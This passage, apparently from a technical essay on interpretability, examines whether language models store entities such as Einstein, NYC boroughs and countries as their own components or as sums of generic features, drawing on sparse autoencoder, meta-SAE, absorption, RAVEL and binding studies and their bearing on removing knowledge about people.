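A model that can name every borough evidently knows about the boroughs that have no latent. Templeton and colleagues point out that a missing latent does not mean missing information, because the model can combine several features to refer to one thing. In their example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" are together enough to specify New York City. (Buffalo also fits, unless "large" is strict enough to exclude it.)

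If Claude represents the missing boroughs this way, the sum hypothesis is right about them, and they have no separate component to delete. But the SAEs left up to 35 percent of the variance in the activations unexplained, and a borough's own direction could lie in that part. Claude would then have a component specific to the borough, but the dictionary was too small to include it.

Replacing the vector at a borough's name with the SAE's reconstruction of it could tell these cases apart. If Claude could still answer questions about the borough, the combination of latents would be sufficient. If Claude could answer only with the original vector, the dictionary would lack something Claude needed. Until someone runs this test, the missing 40 percent of boroughs are not evidence for either view.

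### Dictionaries since 2024

The figures from Claude 3 Sonnet describe one layer of one old model. Lindsey and colleagues later found features specific to Michael Jordan in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so entity features are not unique to Claude 3 Sonnet. Much of the open work since then has extended SAEs to newer models and more layers instead of making the dictionaries larger. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. The largest of these dictionaries have about a million latents, so if Anthropic's rule holds for these models, the dictionaries should have latents for fewer entities than the 34-million-latent dictionary from 2024.

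*Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. According to Alibaba Cloud, they were trained on 0.5 billion tokens. A name that occurs once in a billion tokens has about a 60 percent chance of being absent from a sample of that size, and an SAE cannot learn a latent for a name that is absent from its training data.

### People whom few texts mention

This is a problem for removal because the people most likely to request it are probably private individuals, not Einstein or Thatcher. Someone whose name appears once in a billion tokens is obscure by the standards of a dictionary but not necessarily by those of the model. In ten trillion tokens of training text, the name would appear about 10,000 times, which could be enough for the model to learn a good deal about them. The frequency rule would still predict no latent. (Anthropic did not test people's names, so applying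 the rule to them is an extrapolation.)

Without a latent for the person, the dictionary offers only generic ones such as "lawyer" or "lives in Ohio", which many other people share.

Better training could help to some extent. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) explains that averaging over the training data multiplies a feature's learning signal by its frequency, and proposes a method that divides this factor out. Otherwise, an SAE can miss rare features. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), an SAE trained on an image model's representations of birds learned no latent for purple underparts because too few of the photographs showed them.

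Another approach is to change the training data. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, started with a general SAE of 16,384 latents and about 9,200 tokens of physics text. They retrieved 13.9 million tokens of related text from a large web collection and trained the SAE further on it. Its latents then covered more of the rare words in physics papers than those of an SAE given the same extra training on general text. This worked without a larger dictionary because concepts that are rare on the web overall are common in text about physics.

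In principle, the same method could produce a latent for a private individual from a collection of texts that mention them. Nobody in these studies has tried it, and there is far less text to retrieve about one person than about a field such as physics. The result would also be hard to interpret, because training an SAE on text that repeats one name thousands of times strongly favors a latent for that name, whether or not the model represents the person with a separate component.

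## The Einstein feature and whether it breaks down into parts

Even when an SAE has a latent for a person, that latent's direction may be a sum of other directions, such as "scientist", "German" and "famous". Leask and colleagues investigated this in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, using an SAE with 49,152 latents applied to the residual stream at layer 8. One of those latents is active on references to Albert Einstein.

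### An SAE trained on another SAE

An ordinary SAE learns from a model's activations. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a *meta-SAE*, on the directions of the first SAE's 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE learns to rebuild each direction as a sum of a few entries from its own dictionary, the *meta-latents*, using about four on average. There are only 2,304 meta-latents, about one for every 21 latents, so the meta-SAE cannot store each direction separately and has to find parts that many latents share.

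For the Einstein latent it uses six. Their strengths, from an early version of the analysis, were:

| Meta-latent | Strength |
|---|---:|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 |
| Famous people | 0.30 |
| Space and astronomy | 0.25 |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 |
| Electricity and energy | 0.20 |
| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 |

Three of these are close to the generic features that the sum hypothesis predicts, and others fit more loosely. Einstein is known for relativity and quantum theory, but these are rarer topics than electricity, and the meta-SAE seems to have used electricity as the nearest common topic. Its astronomy entry also covers astronauts and *Star Wars*. The capital E describes only the spelling of his name. Other latents break down in a similar way, such as the one for the Android operating system, which splits into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian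 cities.

To check more than a few chosen examples, Leask and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write descriptions of the latents and meta-latents. They then showed it the descriptions of the meta-latents active for one latent and asked it to pick that latent out of five. It was right for 73 percent of 1,000 randomly chosen latents, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing.

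The parts therefore carry information about the whole, but the four wrong answers were random latents. The sum hypothesis requires the parts to distinguish Einstein from other scientists, which is much harder than distinguishing him from four unrelated things. Thomas Edison would be a harder case, since he was also famous, worked on electricity and has a name that starts with E. The SAE has an Edison latent, and the cosine between its direction and Einstein's is 0.47.

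### What the meta-SAE leaves out

The meta-SAE explains 55.47 percent of the variance in the latents' directions. If Einstein has an entity-specific component, like e in the vector example, it could lie in the remaining 45 percent.

That percentage is for the whole dictionary, and Einstein's own share may differ. We can estimate it roughly from the strengths in the table. If the six meta-latents had directions of length 1 at right angles to one another, they would account for about 37 percent of the squared length of the Einstein direction (the sum of the squared strengths). Overlap between related parts, such as science and astronomy, would probably raise this figure.

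The researchers acknowledge that the Einstein feature is more than the sum of its meta-latents, but they don't establish what the remainder contains or whether it would break down further. It could be a component that belongs only to Einstein, generic features too rare for a dictionary of 2,304 entries (perhaps including relativity), or errors that the first SAE made when it learned the direction.

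Finding generic parts in the Einstein latent does not decide between the hypotheses either, because both predict them. The hypotheses differ only on whether a component specific to Einstein is left over. Suppose the latent points along physicist + German + famous + e, where e is specific to Einstein and all four parts are equally long and at right angles. A meta-SAE could then explain 75 percent of the latent with shared parts. If e were absent, shared parts could explain all of it.

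A direct test would subtract the six parts from the Einstein direction and check whether the remainder still affects what the model can recall about him. Shi and colleagues point out that the meta-SAE result rests only on the dictionary's directions. It involves no test on the model's activations and no intervention, so it does not show how the latents relate to the units the model uses.

### New information or old parts

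A large dictionary may have an Einstein latent because smaller dictionaries lack some information about him, or because the latent repackages information they already have. Leask and colleagues developed *SAE stitching* to tell these cases apart. They add a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measure the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent is *novel*, meaning that it carries information the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, it is a *reconstruction latent*, meaning that the smaller SAE already had that information and the combined dictionary now includes it twice. A reconstruction latent can replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE.

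They applied this to SAEs of GPT-2 small with between 768 and 98,304 latents. There were too many combinations to test, so as a shortcut they counted a latent as novel if the cosine between its direction and every direction in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. When they compared the SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents, 657 latents in the larger SAE were novel by this rule, and adding them to the smaller one reduced its error by almost 10 percent. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure".

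Some reconstruction latents were similar to several latents in the smaller SAE, as a "blue square" latent would be to both "blue" and "square". This suggested that larger SAEs combine features that smaller ones keep separate, and the team then used the meta-SAE to examine this idea.

By the 0.7 rule, the Einstein latent would count as novel compared with an SAE of 3,072 latents, because its highest cosine with any of them is 0.39. But the rule compares latents one pair at a time, so it can miss a combination of many parts. A sum of six equal parts at right angles has a cosine of 1/√6, or about 0.41, with each part, so it would count as novel even if the smaller SAE contained all six. A sum of three such parts would also count as novel, but a sum of two would not, because its cosine with each part is 0.71.

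The 3,072-latent SAE provides better evidence that the parts are real. Its latents closest to the Einstein direction include those for scientists, prominent figures, Germany and astronomy, almost the same list the meta-SAE produced. Because this SAE learned from GPT-2's activations rather than from another dictionary, the parts are not peculiar to meta-SAEs.

### Why sparse training combines features

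In the coloured-shapes example from the first section, a dictionary of six latents represents a blue square with two latents, while a dictionary of nine uses only one. Suppose the "blue" and "square" directions are at right angles and each has strength 1. Two separate latents then have a total activation of 2, while a single latent pointing halfway between the two directions rebuilds the same vector with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. In SAEs that limit the number of active latents instead of penalising total activation, using the combined latent allows another latent to be active and represent something else.

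However, combined latents take up more of the dictionary. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 separate latents but 100 combined ones, so combining makes sense only for a large SAE and for combinations that are common in the text. Einstein meets both conditions here. The strengths of the six parts add up to 1.46 and still leave much of the Einstein direction unexplained, while the Einstein latent covers all of it at a strength of 1.

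### How a general latent loses cases

Colours and shapes can vary independently, but the specific feature "Einstein" always occurs with the general feature "scientist". When features are related this way, sparse training can produce *feature absorption*, in which the latent for the general feature stops responding to the specific case.

A small calculation shows why. Let "scientist" and an Einstein-specific feature e have directions at right angles, with strength 1 whenever they are present. On 9 percent of inputs, only "scientist" is present. On 1 percent, both are, and on the remaining 90 percent, neither is. If each feature has its own latent, the expected total activation is

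0.09 × 1 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.11

Now let the second latent point along (scientist + e)/√2, which also has length 1. On the inputs about Einstein, this latent can rebuild the whole vector by itself with an activation of √2, and the "scientist" latent can stay at zero. The expected total becomes

0.09 × 1 + 0.01 × √2 ≈ 0.104

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, but the absorbed one has about 5 percent less total activation, so its sparsity penalty is lower. The total also doesn't rise on the way from the other dictionary to the absorbed one. It is already down to about 0.106 when the second latent has taken over only half of the "scientist" part.

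In a version by Shi and colleagues, directions can have any length, and the penalty falls further, to 0.10. Many SAEs fix the length at 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the directions longer. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *C2R* that fixing the length does not prevent absorption, and neither does limiting the number of active latents, since absorption reduces two active latents to one.

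After absorption, a latent that appears to mean "scientist" really means "scientist, except Einstein". Its strongest examples would still all be scientists, so they would not show that Einstein is missing.

Shi and colleagues describe a real case that David Chanin and others found in Gemma 2 2B. A latent for words beginning with S does not activate on "short", but a latent for the word itself does. Switching off the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for S as the word's first letter by more than 6 on the scale of its output scores, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the first-letter direction from the "short" latent, so the specific latent was supplying the general information about the first letter.

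Across many SAEs, average absorption rates reached about 35 percent, and they were higher in larger and sparser ones. These figures cover only first-letter spelling and depend on thresholds that the researchers chose by hand. Still, the capital E in the Einstein latent looks like the same effect, and a general latent for words starting with E might well not activate on his name.

### Does the model or the SAE combine the parts?

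The meta-SAE team argues that when a model processes "Einstein", it probably also represents "German" and "physicist". Einstein always entails these properties, so the sparsest dictionary has an Einstein latent that writes all of them at once. On this view, the properties are the model's own features, and the SAE combines them into one latent.

One reader objected online that even an ideal dictionary might be compressible into a smaller, less accurate meta-SAE, as long as the meta-SAE could discard rare properties with little loss of accuracy. If so, compressing a dictionary would not prove that its latents are composite. One of the researchers replied that the latents of an ideal dictionary would share no structure for a meta-SAE to capture, but was unsure whether such a dictionary is possible or even desirable.

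The objection is reasonable for the 55 percent figure, which would be more informative if compared with the result of the same procedure on unrelated directions. It doesn't explain why Einstein's parts include "German" and "scientist". But it also applies to any claim to have found basic units, because the parts depend on how many entries the meta-SAE has. With 49,152 entries, the meta-SAE would just copy the original latents. The researchers do not claim that their meta-latents are the model's basic units.

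There is good evidence that SAEs can combine and divide features by themselves. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment with points drawn from two round clouds, so the data contained only two features. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents still scored better on the training objective than the best dictionary of two.

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found groups of latents in Gemma 2 2B that work together. In phrases about quantities, one latent is always active on the word "of", while the "some of" and "all of" latents vary in strength. The "some of" latent is stronger in "many of", and the "all of" latent is stronger in "almost all of". Such groups were smaller and rarer in larger SAEs, so whether a meaning appears as one latent or several depends partly on the SAE, as with the San Francisco latents in Claude.

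Changing the penalty can also reverse the preference for absorption. Jin and colleagues add a term that, for each latent, takes the square root of the sum of its squared activations across a batch. In a batch of 100 inputs that matches the calculation above, separate latents score √10 + 1, or about 4.16, and the absorbed pair scores √9 + √2, or about 4.41, so the separate pair now has the lower penalty. Jin and colleagues apply the term mainly to latents with similar directions, since it would otherwise merge unrelated features. Changing the penalty would therefore move the boundaries between latents even though GPT-2's vectors stayed the same.

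### Dictionaries that discourage combinations

If packaging is a fault of the training method, a better method should reduce it. In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) trained an SAE and a meta-SAE together on GPT-2 large and penalised the SAE for latents that the meta-SAE could easily rebuild. With the best settings, the average correlation between the activity of different latents fell by 7.5 percent and a score for how well the latents matched their written descriptions rose by 7.6 percent, but reconstruction error rose by 9.3 percent.

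A stronger penalty made the results worse, increasing correlations and raising the error by 13 to 20 percent. Levinson attributes this to the penalty forcing directions apart even where their overlap reflected real structure in the data. If so, some of the shared structure among latents is more than an artefact of sparse training.

The method's clearest successes were also unlike Einstein. In Gemma 2 9B, one latent for "cookies" covered both baking and web browsers, and the new training produced a separate latent for each meaning. This split removes a confusion, because a mention of cookies normally has only one of these meanings. Einstein, however, is German and a scientist at the same time, so splitting a latent for him replaces a compact description with a longer one. Levinson grants that a separate Einstein latent may still be justified.

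*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds a hierarchy into the dictionary. Each specific latent has a more general parent and can be active only when the parent is, so it cannot turn the parent off completely. In GPT-2 small, this produced far less absorption and far fewer combined latents than a standard SAE, but more dead latents.

In such a dictionary, a "scientist" latent with an Einstein latent below it would have to stay active on Einstein, so the Einstein latent could mainly encode what "scientist" leaves out. But each latent has only one parent, and Einstein is both a scientist and a German, neither of which is a kind of the other. A tree therefore suits people less well than it suits nested categories such as "animal" and "bird". Shi and colleagues also caution, about an earlier nested design, that building a hierarchy into an SAE does not show that the model uses one.

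Cao and colleagues also found that latents can be active together without being related in meaning. One latent for time expressions such as "today" and "morning" appeared to be the parent of a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" only because it was weakly active on those words. So even if a "German" latent were active whenever the Einstein latent was, that alone would not show that one is part of the other.

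### When two latents are the same feature

Whether the "German" part of the Einstein direction is the same feature as the SAE's ordinary German latent depends on how one compares them. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) compare latents by their directions, the inputs on which they are active, and their effects on the output. They prove that even when the SAEs reconstruct their inputs perfectly, two latents can have identical directions and never be active together, or have directions at right angles and always be active together.

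Absorption creates this kind of disagreement. When the Einstein latent has absorbed "German", the two latents' directions overlap, but the German latent does not activate on inputs where the Einstein latent does. A meta-SAE compares only directions, so it would find "German" in the Einstein latent whether or not the German latent activates with it.

Suvorikova and colleagues treat the match between two latents as a matter of degree. In their model of absorption, they measure what fraction of a general latent's squared activity moves to the specific one. In the calculation above, that fraction would be 0.01 out of 0.10, or 10 percent.

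Even two SAEs of the same size can contain different latents if they start training from different random values. For GPT-2 small, Leask and colleagues found a close match for 94 percent of latents. In a similar comparison on Llama 3 8B, the two SAEs shared only 30 percent. An Einstein latent that appears in one SAE might therefore be missing from another.

GPT-2 probably represents features like "German" and "scientist" when it processes Einstein's name, because SAEs of different sizes keep finding them. Later layers of other models also extract generic attributes, such as a person's sport, from people's names. The SAE, rather than GPT-2, probably combines the "German" and "scientist" features into one latent. None of this settles whether GPT-2 also has a component specific to Einstein.

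### What a deletion takes with it

Switching off the Einstein latent removes everything it writes. If the latent has a strength of 10 at a mention of his name, this subtracts about 3 units of "science" and 2 units of "German", along with anything specific to him. If absorption has stopped the general latents from firing on Einstein, there may be no other latent to supply those parts, and the model could stop treating him as a scientist.

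This may be desirable if the aim is for the model to forget everything about Einstein, but it is a problem if the model should still understand that a passage is about a German scientist. A more careful method would subtract only what is left of the Einstein direction after taking out the six shared parts. That would work only if the remainder identifies him, which nobody has established.

The side effects are at least limited to text that activates the Einstein latent, so Heisenberg's vector is unchanged in a passage that never activates it. Removing the latent's whole direction from every input would do more damage, as with the Golden Gate Bridge latent. The Edison latent's direction has a cosine of 0.47 with the Einstein latent's, so it would lose 22 percent of its squared length. The direction of the latent for mentions of "physics" has a cosine of 0.50 and would lose 25 percent.

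Deleting a general latent can instead miss cases. In the calculation above, switching off "scientist" would affect nine out of ten inputs that contain the feature but leave it intact for Einstein. At the highest absorption rates for first letters, the deletion could miss about a third of cases. Checking it only on inputs that activate the general latent would not reveal the missed cases, since they do not activate that latent.

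Larger dictionaries do not clearly make deletion more precise. Leask and colleagues ran a benchmark that deletes the latents most relevant to one category of text, then compares how much this damages a classifier for that category and classifiers for other categories. Scores generally fell as the GPT-2 dictionaries grew, though not steadily. This is weak evidence, because an audit reported by Shi and colleagues found the benchmark very noisy. When the test deleted 50 latents, repeated scores for the same dictionary typically varied by about 23 percent of their average.

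Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. To study a specific person, the dictionary has to be large enough to contain a latent for that person. A smaller dictionary may work better for a general concept, because its general latents should have lost fewer cases.

A meta-SAE could also help find the missed cases. Its "German" meta-latent is active for the Einstein latent and for other latents whose directions contain the same part, whether or not the ordinary German latent is active. In principle, someone could then subtract "German" from each of those directions and leave the rest of each direction unchanged.

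## Changing one attribute of a city or country and leaving the rest

If a model represents Paris as a sum of attributes such as "in France", "French-speaking" and "in Europe", we should be able to replace "in France" with "in Japan" and leave the others unchanged. The model would then place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language.

The own-unit hypothesis predicts that changing one attribute alone will fail. If one unit stands for Paris as a whole, the vector has no separate part for the country, and replacing that unit with Tokyo's changes every attribute at once. Under the identifier hypothesis, the result should depend on the layer. A swap in an early layer, where the vector mainly identifies the city, should change every attribute, while a swap in a later layer could change one retrieved attribute at a time.

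We could replace the country in a network's vector for Paris even if that vector contained a component specific to Paris as well as generic features such as "in France", "French-speaking" and "in Europe". A successful swap therefore would not prove that the vector is only a sum of generic features.

### Copying part of one city's vector into another's

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for this kind of swap. It covers 3,552 cities, 928 Nobel laureates, 986 verbs, 563 physical objects and 799 occupations. Each type has four to six attributes, which for cities are country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude.

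Suppose we want to find the part of a city's vector that holds its continent. We run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and save the vector at the end of the city's name. We then run it on "Paris is in the continent of" and copy part of Tokyo's vector into the vector for Paris. If that part is a single direction v of length 1, the swap is

h_Paris ← h_Paris + (h_Tokyo·v − h_Paris·v) v

If there are several directions at right angles to each other, we do the same for each. The model's answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". When we repeat the swap on "People in Paris speak", the answer should still be "French". The copied values come from a real prompt, which avoids the unnaturally large activations found in many steering experiments.

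The *Cause* score is the fraction of swaps that change the targeted attribute to the second entity's value. The *Iso* score (for isolation) is the fraction that leave the other attributes unchanged. The overall score is their average:

Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

An intervention that did nothing would score about 50 on this average. Its Iso score would be 100 percent, because the test generally uses only facts that the model gets right. Its Cause score would be close to zero, because it would succeed only on pairs of entities that share the attribute. A method therefore has to beat 50 before its score is much evidence about separate attributes.

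Huang and colleagues tested several methods on Llama 2 7B. Versions of *distributed alignment search* (DAS) worked best. DAS trains a set of directions so that swapping the activations along them produces the desired answers. The multi-task version also trains the directions so that the swap leaves other attributes unchanged. The researchers also trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 latents on Wikipedia sentences about each type of entity, and used a classifier to choose the latents for each attribute. The scores below, out of 100, are for entities or prompts that were not in the training data.

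| What the swap replaces | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Directions from multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |
| Directions from DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Selected neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Selected SAE latents | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| The whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |

By the arithmetic above, the SAE did slightly worse than leaving the model alone. One possible reason is that a swap through an SAE also replaces the vector with an imperfect reconstruction. The other methods in the table do not have this problem.

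The best directions partly separated the attributes and used only about 4 percent of the dimensions. Still, 60 to 66 is well short of the 100 that a clean sum of independent attributes would allow.

### Which attributes come apart

Results varied widely between attributes. Language could be separated from continent, but country could not be separated from language, nor latitude from longitude. With ordinary DAS, swapping the directions for a city's continent also changed its time zone 62 percent of the time. Multi-task training largely removed that side effect but did not separate the two difficult pairs.

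The same pairs were difficult for all five supervised methods, so the cause probably lies in the model. Country and language may share directions, or the model may store them separately and work out the language from the country in later layers, so that changing Paris's country to Japan also changes its language to Japanese. A swap has the same effect in both cases, so RAVEL cannot distinguish them. The second explanation fits latitude and longitude less well, because neither implies the other. Perhaps the model stores a location as a whole instead of as two separate numbers.

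The results also changed with depth. In early layers, directions that worked for the training cities did not work for new ones. From layer 8, the country directions had a fairly high Cause score, but their Iso score was only about 50 percent. The Iso score reached 80 percent by layer 16, halfway through the model, where the overall score was highest.

This pattern fits the identifier hypothesis. If an early vector mainly encodes which city it is, a "country" direction learned from some cities is unlikely to work for others. Once the model has retrieved the country, the same direction can work for every city. The pattern also fits the work on athletes, in which the sport became easier to read as the early layers processed the name. But the country may already have its own direction in early layers that DAS fails to find.

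With the difficult pairs, removing one fact about a person or place may also change the other fact in the pair. For example, an edit that removes someone's country of birth may change the model's answers about their language, even if the method finds exactly the right directions.

### Newer scores

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) included the city part of RAVEL in a larger benchmark and tested newer models. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reported the results of an open competition on that benchmark. The table gives the percentage of correct outcomes in Llama 3.1 8B, at the best layer for each method.

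| What the swap replaces | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Directions trained with a non-linear step | 89 | 79 | 79 |
| Directions from DAS | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| Selected neurons | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| Selected SAE latents | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| The whole vector | 62 | 53 | 57 |

Half of the questions ask about the attribute that should change and half about one that should stay the same, so leaving the model unchanged scores at least 50 percent. Scores for continent are higher partly because there are few continents, so two random cities often share one. For language, swapping selected SAE latents was no better than swapping everything.

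The increase from 64 to 79 for country suggests that attributes are more separable than ordinary DAS can detect. But Arad and colleagues warn that a non-linear method may be flexible enough to find features that the model does not have. The winning entry used the non-linear step only during training, which reduces this risk but does not eliminate it.

*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a second transformer to read a description such as "the country of a city" and choose which tokens and directions to swap. It achieved the best results to date on the full RAVEL benchmark with Llama 3 8B, including for Nobel laureates. For a laureate, a successful swap could change Einstein's field from physics to chemistry, using Marie Curie as the source, and leave his year of birth unchanged. The researchers caution that as these methods grow more powerful, they may add information to the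 model instead of finding what it already contains.

SAEs now score higher on RAVEL than they did in 2024. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports a score of 70.6 for a Gemma 2 2B SAE, and five repeated runs gave almost the same overall score. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (October 2026) reports 71.7 for one of its SAEs, with 69.8 for Cause and 73.6 for Iso.

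These figures are not directly comparable with the 48.6 for Llama 2, because the model, the SAEs and the method of choosing latents are all different. The newer test trains a mask to pick the latents that make the swaps succeed, so some of the improvement may come from the mask.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the SAE's own training contributes. SAEs whose directions had to stay close to their random starting values scored 73 on RAVEL, compared with 72 for fully trained SAEs. If nearly random directions do as well as learned ones, the score cannot show that an SAE has found the model's own "country" feature.

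Directions kept "close to random" can still learn a good deal, however. Each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value, which still allows a cosine of up to 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that value. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the score fell to between 57 and 62. Training the directions therefore helps, but less than a score of 72 would suggest.

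### Groups of latents for countries and relations

Swapping a few latents in one layer may be a poor test if a model represents a country with many latents across many layers. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, looked for whole groups of latents instead. They attached SAEs to every layer of Gemma 2 2B and gave it prompts about the capital, currency and language of ten countries.

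For each prompt, they kept the five most active latents at every token. They linked two latents in neighbouring layers when their activity across the tokens correlated above 0.9, then discarded any latent that was active on more than 1 percent of ordinary text. The remaining linked groups are called *components*. Usually only two or three components per prompt had much effect on the answer, typically one for the country and one for the relation, such as "capital of".

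The China component was identical in prompts about China's capital and its currency. Before Deng and colleagues switched it off in the capital prompt, the model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97 percent. Afterward, "Beijing" was no longer among the top five answers, which were all capitals of other countries: Madrid, Warsaw, Rome, Paris and Berlin. When they switched off the "capital" component instead, the China component remained, and the top answers included "China", "Beijing" and "Shanghai".

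None of the five European capitals is closely linked to China. If the component had held only what is specific to China and left a generic "Asian" feature active, Tokyo should have been more likely than Warsaw. The same thing happened with Nigeria, where the top answers became cities outside Africa, such as Islamabad, Kathmandu and Tehran. Either the component also includes the continent, or the model does not use the continent to predict a capital.

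### Asking about China and getting Abuja

Deng and colleagues then switched off the component for the country in the question and amplified the component for another country. They did the same with the components for relations, and then with both kinds at once.

In one example, the researchers asked a model for China's currency. They switched off its "China" and "currency" features and amplified "Nigeria" and "capital". The model then gave "Abuja", Nigeria's capital, a probability of 70 percent and "Lagos", its largest city, 25 percent. When they amplified "language" instead of "capital", it gave "English" a probability of 96 percent.

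| Component replaced | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Country | 96% | 93% |
| Relation | 93% | 97% |
| Both | 90% | 92% |

These success rates are for prompts worded differently from those used to find the components. Using only the most influential latent for each country and relation lowered the rates to 83, 83 and 75 percent in the smaller model, so the groups contain more than one useful latent.

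The result shows a different sort of composition from the one RAVEL tests. A question about China's capital combines an entity with a relation, and the model seems to keep the two in separate components. The result doesn't show whether "China" itself is a combination of generic features, because its component could contain latents that also respond to Japan or latents that respond only to China.

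In the removal test, Deng and colleagues switched off components for one country and fact and asked about others, and accuracy stayed at or near 100 percent. Switching off an inactive latent has no effect, so the result suggests that the China latents are mostly inactive, or at least unimportant, in questions about Germany or Nigeria. This is evidence against each country being purely a sum of shared latents. As with Einstein, though, an SAE may have packed generic features into latents for individual countries. The test also made few comparisons, and none with places closely tied to China, such as Hong Kong or Shanghai.

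The components also differed in depth. Eight of the ten country components began in the first layer, and some continued through almost the whole network. The relation components were mainly in the last half or quarter. Early latents are less surprising for a country than for a person, because a name such as "China" is often a single token, so the model does not have to join a first name to a surname to identify the entity.

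Other kinds of knowledge were less modular. In translation, replacing both the word and the target language worked 64 percent of the time. Replacing both a verb and the operation applied to it, such as giving the past tense or an antonym, worked only 19 percent of the time, and switching off the components involved damaged unrelated tasks. Deng and colleagues also picked components partly by hand, choosing ones that changed the answers in the expected way. The high figures for countries may therefore be close to the best the method can do.

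### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues report a related swap in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". Although the prompt never mentions Texas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". A more direct path also led from Dallas to Austin.

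When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". Dallas was still in the prompt, so the later layers must have computed the capital from the state features.

This is good evidence that "in Texas" is a separate part of what the model retrieves about Dallas. Other Texan cities share the feature, and the model uses it as an input to a further step, whereas a swap in RAVEL only has to change the attribute that the question asks for. But the Dallas experiment did not check whether other facts about the city, such as its sports teams, stayed the same after the swap, so it tests the equivalent of RAVEL's Cause score but not its Iso score.

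### Neurons that serve a relation

The parts that handle "capital of" are generic in a different way, because they work for any country. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched Llama 2 models for neurons associated with one relation regardless of the entity. They then switched those neurons off and tested the model on facts involving that relation and others.

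No single neuron carried a relation, and the effect of switching neurons off grew with the number switched off. Some neurons served several relations, including ones with little obvious connection. Switching off the neurons for one relation could also improve the model's recall of facts involving another. This may be because relations compete, so that removing one makes it easier for the model to follow the rest.

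These neurons are the wrong target for removing an entity. Switching off the "capital of" neurons to hide the capital of France would also damage the model's answers about Nigeria and Japan. The linear maps that extract an attribute from any subject's vector have the same limitation, because they are also specific to a relation rather than an entity.

### People who exist only in the prompt

The entities so far were ones the model learned about in training. A prompt can also introduce someone new, for example by stating that a man called Alex sells beans and a man called John sells pies. The model has never encountered this Alex, so it cannot have a neuron or direction reserved for him, but it can still answer correctly when asked what he sells.

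To do this, the model has to keep track of which item belongs to which person, which is called the *binding* problem. If it only added up "Alex", "John", "bean" and "pie", the sum wouldn't show who sells what.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that models use *binding IDs* to track which attribute belongs to which entity. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, explain that under this proposal the model adds one vector to both "Alex" and "bean", and a different vector to both "John" and "pie". When a question mentions Alex, the model selects the item with the matching vector. Feng and Steinhardt made a model swap two entities' attributes by changing only these vectors.

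Dai and colleagues asked what the vectors contain. They used texts that place seven objects in seven boxes. One text puts the coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. They collected Llama 2 7B's vectors for the box names and looked for the directions along which these vectors varied most. In the middle layers, one of these directions followed the order in which the text mentioned the boxes.

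They then moved the vector for Box Z along this direction in steps:

x* = x + αBᵀ(Bx + βv)

Here x is the original vector, B picks out the order directions, v is the size of a step, β is the number of steps, and α sets the strength. After one step, the model answered that Box Z contained the stone. After two, it answered "map". The steps did not match the order perfectly, since a third gave "map" again and a fourth skipped the coat and gave "string". Dai and colleagues explain that each place in the order covers a range of values, so a step can stay within a range or jump over one.

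With α = 3, the value Dai and colleagues used, the formula also makes the existing part of the vector along these directions four times as large, even when β is zero. The experiment therefore changes the vector more than an ordinary change of order would. More reassuringly, a second test had a similar effect when it added the average difference, along the same directions, between boxes mentioned first and boxes mentioned later. They also found order directions in Llama 3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia.

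An order label works much like the call number in the identifier hypothesis. It contains no information about the coffee or the box, but the model can use it to find one from the other. It is also generic, because the label for "mentioned first" applies to whichever entity comes first. A model can therefore distinguish two otherwise similar strangers, at least within one text, without a component reserved for either.

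Order labels cannot explain how a model stores Einstein, since they disappear with the text and could not distinguish thousands of people across a training set. But they matter when testing whether someone has removed him from a model, because a model with no stored facts about Einstein could still bind "physicist" and "born in Ulm" to his name if the prompt supplied them. A fair test of removal therefore has to use questions that leave out the facts the model is supposed to have lost.

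## Training a model to forget Harry Potter and other entities

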